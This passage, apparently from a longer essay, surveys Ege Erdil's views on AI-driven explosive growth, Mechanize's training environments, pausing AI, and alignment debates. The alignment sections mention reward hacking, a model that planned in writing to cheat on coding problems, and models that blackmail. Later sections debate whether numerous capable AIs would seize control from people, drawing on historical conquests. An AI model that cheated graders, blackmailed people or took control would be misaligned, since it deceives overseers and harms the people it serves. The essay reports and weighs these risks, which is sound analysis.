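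GATE doesn't model wages, but Korinek and Suh's simulation with 18% growth does. Cunningham reports that wages in it fall by about 85% once automation passes a threshold, although everyone still has a job. Most of the gain in output goes to the owners of the machines.

### The economists' case against

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) answer "Probably not", though they accept part of this argument. They expect AI to keep improving very fast, and say that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth below 10%. A textbook model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour, for the same reason that Erdil and Besiroglu give. But Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline.

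They recommend thinking about how rich people will be before choosing a growth rate, because modest-sounding rates compound quickly.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size of the economy after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.6 times today's |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times |

Moll and Imas argue that explosive growth requires five conditions to hold together. Automation must be fast and reach the whole economy, people must keep spending heavily on what AI produces, someone must be able to buy the extra output, cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain, and automated research must make technology advance explosively.

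Much of their disagreement with Erdil is about dates. Their window closes between 2036 and 2041, and his median for full automation is 2040. In spring 2025 he did not expect growth to exceed even 5% until about 2060, which made him more cautious about the near future than they are. That forecast has probably moved earlier since. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes a paper by Jones with a similar timetable. Moll and Imas have also bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. Erdil could expect them to win that bet without changing his mind about what full automation would do.

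As food, software and manufactured goods get cheaper, people may spend more of their income on things that AI can't supply, such as care from another person or a house in a particular place. Growth would then depend increasingly on the slowest parts of the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula includes this effect. They guess that people will insist on human work for 5 to 10% of today's tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, and therefore expect output to rise at least a thousandfold. If the share were 25% and the elasticity one third, output would rise only eightfold. Spread over fifteen years, that would be average growth of 15% a year. No one has measured the share or the elasticity for an economy in which AI can do nearly everything.

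Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about AI policy, considers the paper useful as a thought experiment but limited in its method. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu's opponent raised a similar objection, that a model's simplifications become riskier the further it is applied from the conditions it was built to explain. Besiroglu answered that growth had already sped up enormously after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, and that poor countries catching up with rich ones had often grown by more than 10% a year. The earlier accelerations are the better precedent, because countries that are catching up can copy existing technology, while the world as a whole has no richer economy to copy.

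### What current data can test

Current GDP figures can't test Erdil's claim about what happens when AI can replace workers throughout the economy, because most work still needs people. Spending on new data centres counts towards GDP even if the finished buildings stand idle, so a construction boom is little evidence for or against his mechanism.

Employment figures come closer to measuring replacement, but job losses in a few occupations can't show how fast output would grow once AI could do the rest. The figures are more useful for testing Erdil and Barnett's prediction that large job losses will come before the boom. If that prediction is right, losses should spread across many occupations and age groups well before growth approaches 30%.

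## Automating work, pausing AI and living with advanced AI

Erdil thinks full automation is a long way off and wants it to come sooner, so he helped found Mechanize. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) put workers' total pay at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. They said they wanted to realise the potential of automating all this work "as soon as possible".

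Mechanize sells simulated workplaces to the leading AI laboratories. The Decoder describes the simulations as imitation offices with email inboxes, Slack, code editors and web browsers. The company began with software engineering, where a model might have to fix a faulty application or add a feature to a program. The model gets a grade for the result. The laboratory uses that grade as a reward in training, so the model learns to do more of whatever scored well.

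### The case for going faster

In *The future of AI is already written*, founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that someone will automate all work whatever they do. They point out that separate inventors often reach the same result at about the same time. For example, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Countries have restricted nuclear power because coal and gas can do the same job, but many built nuclear weapons, which have no substitute. The founders consider the worldwide avoidance of human cloning weak evidence of restraint, since cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. AI that replaces workers would bring benefits quickly, so they conclude that the only choice is whether to hasten it.

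These examples suggest only that nobody could have prevented the discovery for long. But many critics of Mechanize are asking for a delay, and Barnett and colleagues concede that one may be possible. The case for hurrying therefore depends on what would be lost by delaying.

Erdil told Patel in April 2025 that each year of delay in developing advanced AI might lead to the deaths of 100 million or more people alive today, because advanced AI would bring new medical treatments. At $10 million a life, a figure sometimes used in rich countries, the loss would be a quadrillion dollars, several times what the world produces in a year. His estimate of deaths is too high, since about 60 million people die each year from all causes, but even a fraction of his estimate would be an enormous loss.

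Erdil concluded that people who oppose speeding up must care a great deal about the distant future and believe they can influence it, but that doesn't follow. Sixty million is about 0.7% of the people now alive. Someone who cared only about people alive today should still accept a year's delay if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points, even if AI would otherwise end all deaths at once. The case for delay therefore depends on whether it would make AI safer, and Erdil said that was not obvious to him either way.

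### Who would benefit, and who might not

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to live far better after full automation, even though wages will collapse, because they will have income from property, investments and government payments. They compare this to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens enjoy generous pensions. They calculate that if the American economy and its tax revenue grew tenfold, everyone could retire at 18 on more than $150,000 a year.

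The essay admits that people who own almost nothing might starve, but considers the risk small for citizens of rich democracies. Fewer than one person in five lives in such a country. The founders' argument also relies on the growth of welfare spending over the past century, when governments and employers needed workers. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht describes the view that people won their rights because they could strike or revolt. If that is right, full automation would remove much of the pressure that produced the welfare state.

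When Mechanize launched, the researcher Jan Kulveit raised a related objection about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI takes over the roles that gave it to them. Kulveit said that automating the whole economy with no answer to this problem was like rushing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) with no plan for controlling it.

Another objection is to the skills Mechanize teaches AI. At its launch, the company promised to train AI to do long tasks without clear criteria for success, work with others, and change plans when something goes wrong. Richard Ngo, another researcher, replied that these are among the most general skills there are. Ngo expects autonomy to be the last part of AGI to arrive, so a company that trains for it is bringing AGI closer. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected these replies in his newsletter, thezvi, accepts that speeding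 up practical automation could make sense if superintelligence is decades away, but if it is close, the same work leaves less time to prepare. This objection is the hardest for Erdil to answer because he thinks there is up to a 20% chance that superintelligence is close.

### Money and forecasts

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, reacted to the launch by calling Besiroglu a traitor, according to Fortune, and one X user took the launch as a sign that Epoch AI's research had been helping companies build more powerful AI. Fortune also quotes a post on X in which Erdil said he and Besiroglu would stay at Epoch AI "for another month or so". Epoch AI's newsletter published Erdil's essay on multi-decade timelines nine days after the launch, when he was already a founder of a company selling automation.

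Forecasting late dates doesn't obviously help such a company, though. A founder who says full automation is near is more likely to impress investors and customers. Erdil had also given a median forecast of 40 years away in November 2023, well before Mechanize existed. Long timelines could help the company indirectly by making it look safer to speed things up, but it is hard to believe he adopted them for that reason.

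His interests are more relevant to his recommendations. As a founder of Mechanize, Erdil had a financial reason to think full automation desirable, and a pause in AI development would hurt Google DeepMind, where he now works. That is a reason to check his arguments carefully, but people don't always reach conclusions that suit their employers. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board but still told Patel that AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft.

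Patel also has a financial interest in Mechanize. He disclosed his investment when he published the April 2025 interview, and SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) lists him among the investors in the company's later funding round. He nevertheless spent much of the interview asking whether the founders' project was dangerous.

### What he rejects about alignment

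Erdil does not object to aligning AI with what people intend, and suggested to Patel that developers could train today's systems to value happiness and dislike suffering. He disagrees with the argument that training will almost certainly give AI alien goals and that people will have only one chance to get it right.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) respond to the best-known version of this argument, which appears in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected people for reproduction and produced a taste for ice cream. They argue that training an AI to be helpful could likewise leave it with strange desires that nobody chose. The founders reply that evolution can only change genes, which contain nothing a person learns in life, while training directly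 adjusts every connection in the network. They think upbringing is a better comparison. A child raised where everyone considers it wrong to lend money at interest will probably think so too.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that engineers can test their methods only on AI too weak to take over, and that the methods must then work the first time on AI strong enough to do so. The founders see no sharp line between the two. They argue that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world, and they expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can notice problems and fix them. They credit this process with making OpenAI's models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

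The point about evolution is a good one, but direct training has a weakness: it rewards what the grader can see. A model may learn to fool the grader instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The founders accept that this is a real risk, and it applies to any company that sells graded tasks. When Patel mentioned a model that had planned in writing to cheat on coding problems, Erdil compared it to a student who takes a test with the answers printed on the back. The comparison explains the cheating well enough, but it is less reassuring about an AI doing a job that nobody can check.

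### Steering the distant future

Erdil doubts that anyone can do much now to shape the world centuries ahead. Patel offered the campaign against slavery as a counterexample. Erdil replied that slavery ended mainly because it became inefficient in industrial economies, and noted that Russia freed its serfs in the 1860s without British pressure. He thinks individual choices can have lasting effects on things like which languages people speak, but much less effect on which institutions survive. Patel answered that Rome had a sophisticated economy and that, by one historian's account, about a fifth of the people under its rule were slaves, which suggests that economic development doesn't always work against slavery.

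Erdil advises concentrating on the near future, because later effects are too hard to foresee, and building institutions that can adapt. He is sceptical of detailed plans. Before the Second World War, he said, the British government expected more casualties from the first few weeks of bombing than Britain suffered from bombing in six years. Patel pointed out that a single raid on Tokyo later killed 84,000 people. The planners rightly feared bombing but badly misjudged how soon it would become so destructive.

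Erdil expected some arms racing between the United States and China, but doubted that a year's lead in AI would make either country confident enough to start a war. He compared it to fighting the China of 1990 or the Russia of 1970 today, when their nuclear missiles might still deter an attack. At 30% annual growth, a year's lead would equal about nine years of growth at the present rate, a much smaller gap than in his examples. But AI might help a country find and destroy the other side's missiles, and a country that was falling behind might attack while it still could.

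### Too early to pause

By November 2026 Erdil thought it was too early to pause AI development, according to the outline Patel published of Erdil's discussion with Kokotajlo. Patel subtitled the episode "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake," a quotation he doesn't attribute to either guest. If the words are Erdil's, he presumably worries that a pause without public understanding would achieve little or soon collapse.

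In April 2025 he also argued that if researchers had paused AI development in 2016 and spent years studying alignment with the computers of the time, they would have found none of the methods that later proved useful. He expected a pause in 2025 to leave researchers similarly stuck ten years later.

Kokotajlo's group wants a pause as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that a pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious about negotiating a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so slowing down at home is unlikely to be enough.

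In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) argues that regulating AI too little would be far worse than regulating it too much, and that the world is unlikely to give up such a useful technology for good. This is a strong reply to the fear that a pause would become permanent. It is a weaker reply to the worry in the subtitle, because a pause that failed for lack of support could make the next one harder to get.

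Patel had expected a debate, but the two guests agreed on a good deal. Both think that society needs a workable plan even at Erdil's lower odds of an intelligence explosion, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary. This is a change of emphasis for Erdil, who had written in an essay with his co-founders a year earlier that little could stop progress towards full automation. A treaty could still affect the pace and conditions of automation, but it would be worth pursuing only if governments have more control over technology than they suggested in that essay.

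### Whether AI would treat people well

Erdil and Kokotajlo still disagree about how AIs would treat people once the AIs are far more numerous and more capable. Kokotajlo thinks that unless AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control to misaligned AIs within a couple of years. He corrected Patel's suggestion that he expects everyone to be dead by then. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree about how much it matters that today's models mostly seem nice.

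Erdil set out his reasons for optimism in April 2025. He expects AIs to join the existing economy and benefit from its laws and norms, so breaking those laws and norms would hurt them. AIs that already earned nearly all the income would also gain little by taking the rest. He said the United States could easily invade Guatemala but doesn't. He also questioned whether AIs would act as a group, since young people don't band together against the old.

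Patel replied with examples from the history of conquest. The East India Company traded with Indian rulers before it replaced them. Hernán Cortés had to fight a Spanish force sent to arrest him and still conquered Mexico, so conquerors don't have to be united to win. Copies of the same AI might also cooperate more easily with each other than with people. Besiroglu thought people and AIs would prefer a settlement to a wasteful war, but Patel objected that people might accept very poor terms because they had no hope of winning. They also disagreed partly about which futures would be bad. Besiroglu was less troubled by a peaceful loss of control, and Erdil doubted that biological humans would have made all the important decisions forever anyway.

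Erdil's argument about income is also hard to reconcile with *Life after work*. In that essay, people prosper as a small elite supported by AI workers, much as migrants support Qatari citizens. If people receive most of what AIs produce, the AIs would have a lot to gain by taking it. People would have to live well on a tiny share of a vast economy if the AIs keep nearly all of it. That is possible, but Qatari citizens have a state that protects their share, and nobody knows whether people would still have a state that protects theirs.

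Barnett and colleagues compare suspicion of today's models to suspecting that a co-worker has poisoned the home-made cookies they brought to the office, which is unreasonable without evidence of a plot. That is a fair reply to people who dismiss all good behaviour as pretence. However, the co-worker would go to prison for poisoning the office, and the dispute is about AIs that nobody could punish. The founders also say that when models blackmail or cheat, their faults are human rather than alien, but human faults can be dangerous too, as they were in Cortés.

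### If AI came sooner

Several of these conclusions depend more on how quickly advanced AI improves than on when it arrives, so most of Erdil's reasoning would hold for a gradual transition that began in 2028 but not for a sudden one in 2040. Ten years of progress in six months would leave little time to correct mistakes between versions. Erdil also expects many companies to shape the transition together, so no single laboratory's choices would matter very much. He acknowledged to Patel that one person's preferences could have far more influence in a software-only singularity.

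His comparison with 2016 depends on when dangerous systems arrive. Researchers in 2016 had nothing resembling today's models to study. If Kokotajlo is right about 2027, researchers who paused now would already have systems close to the dangerous ones and could learn much more from them.

His arguments about evolution, nuclear deterrence and the harm delay would do to people don't depend on advanced AI arriving late. Better relations with China would be more urgent if AI came sooner, since a treaty could take years to negotiate.
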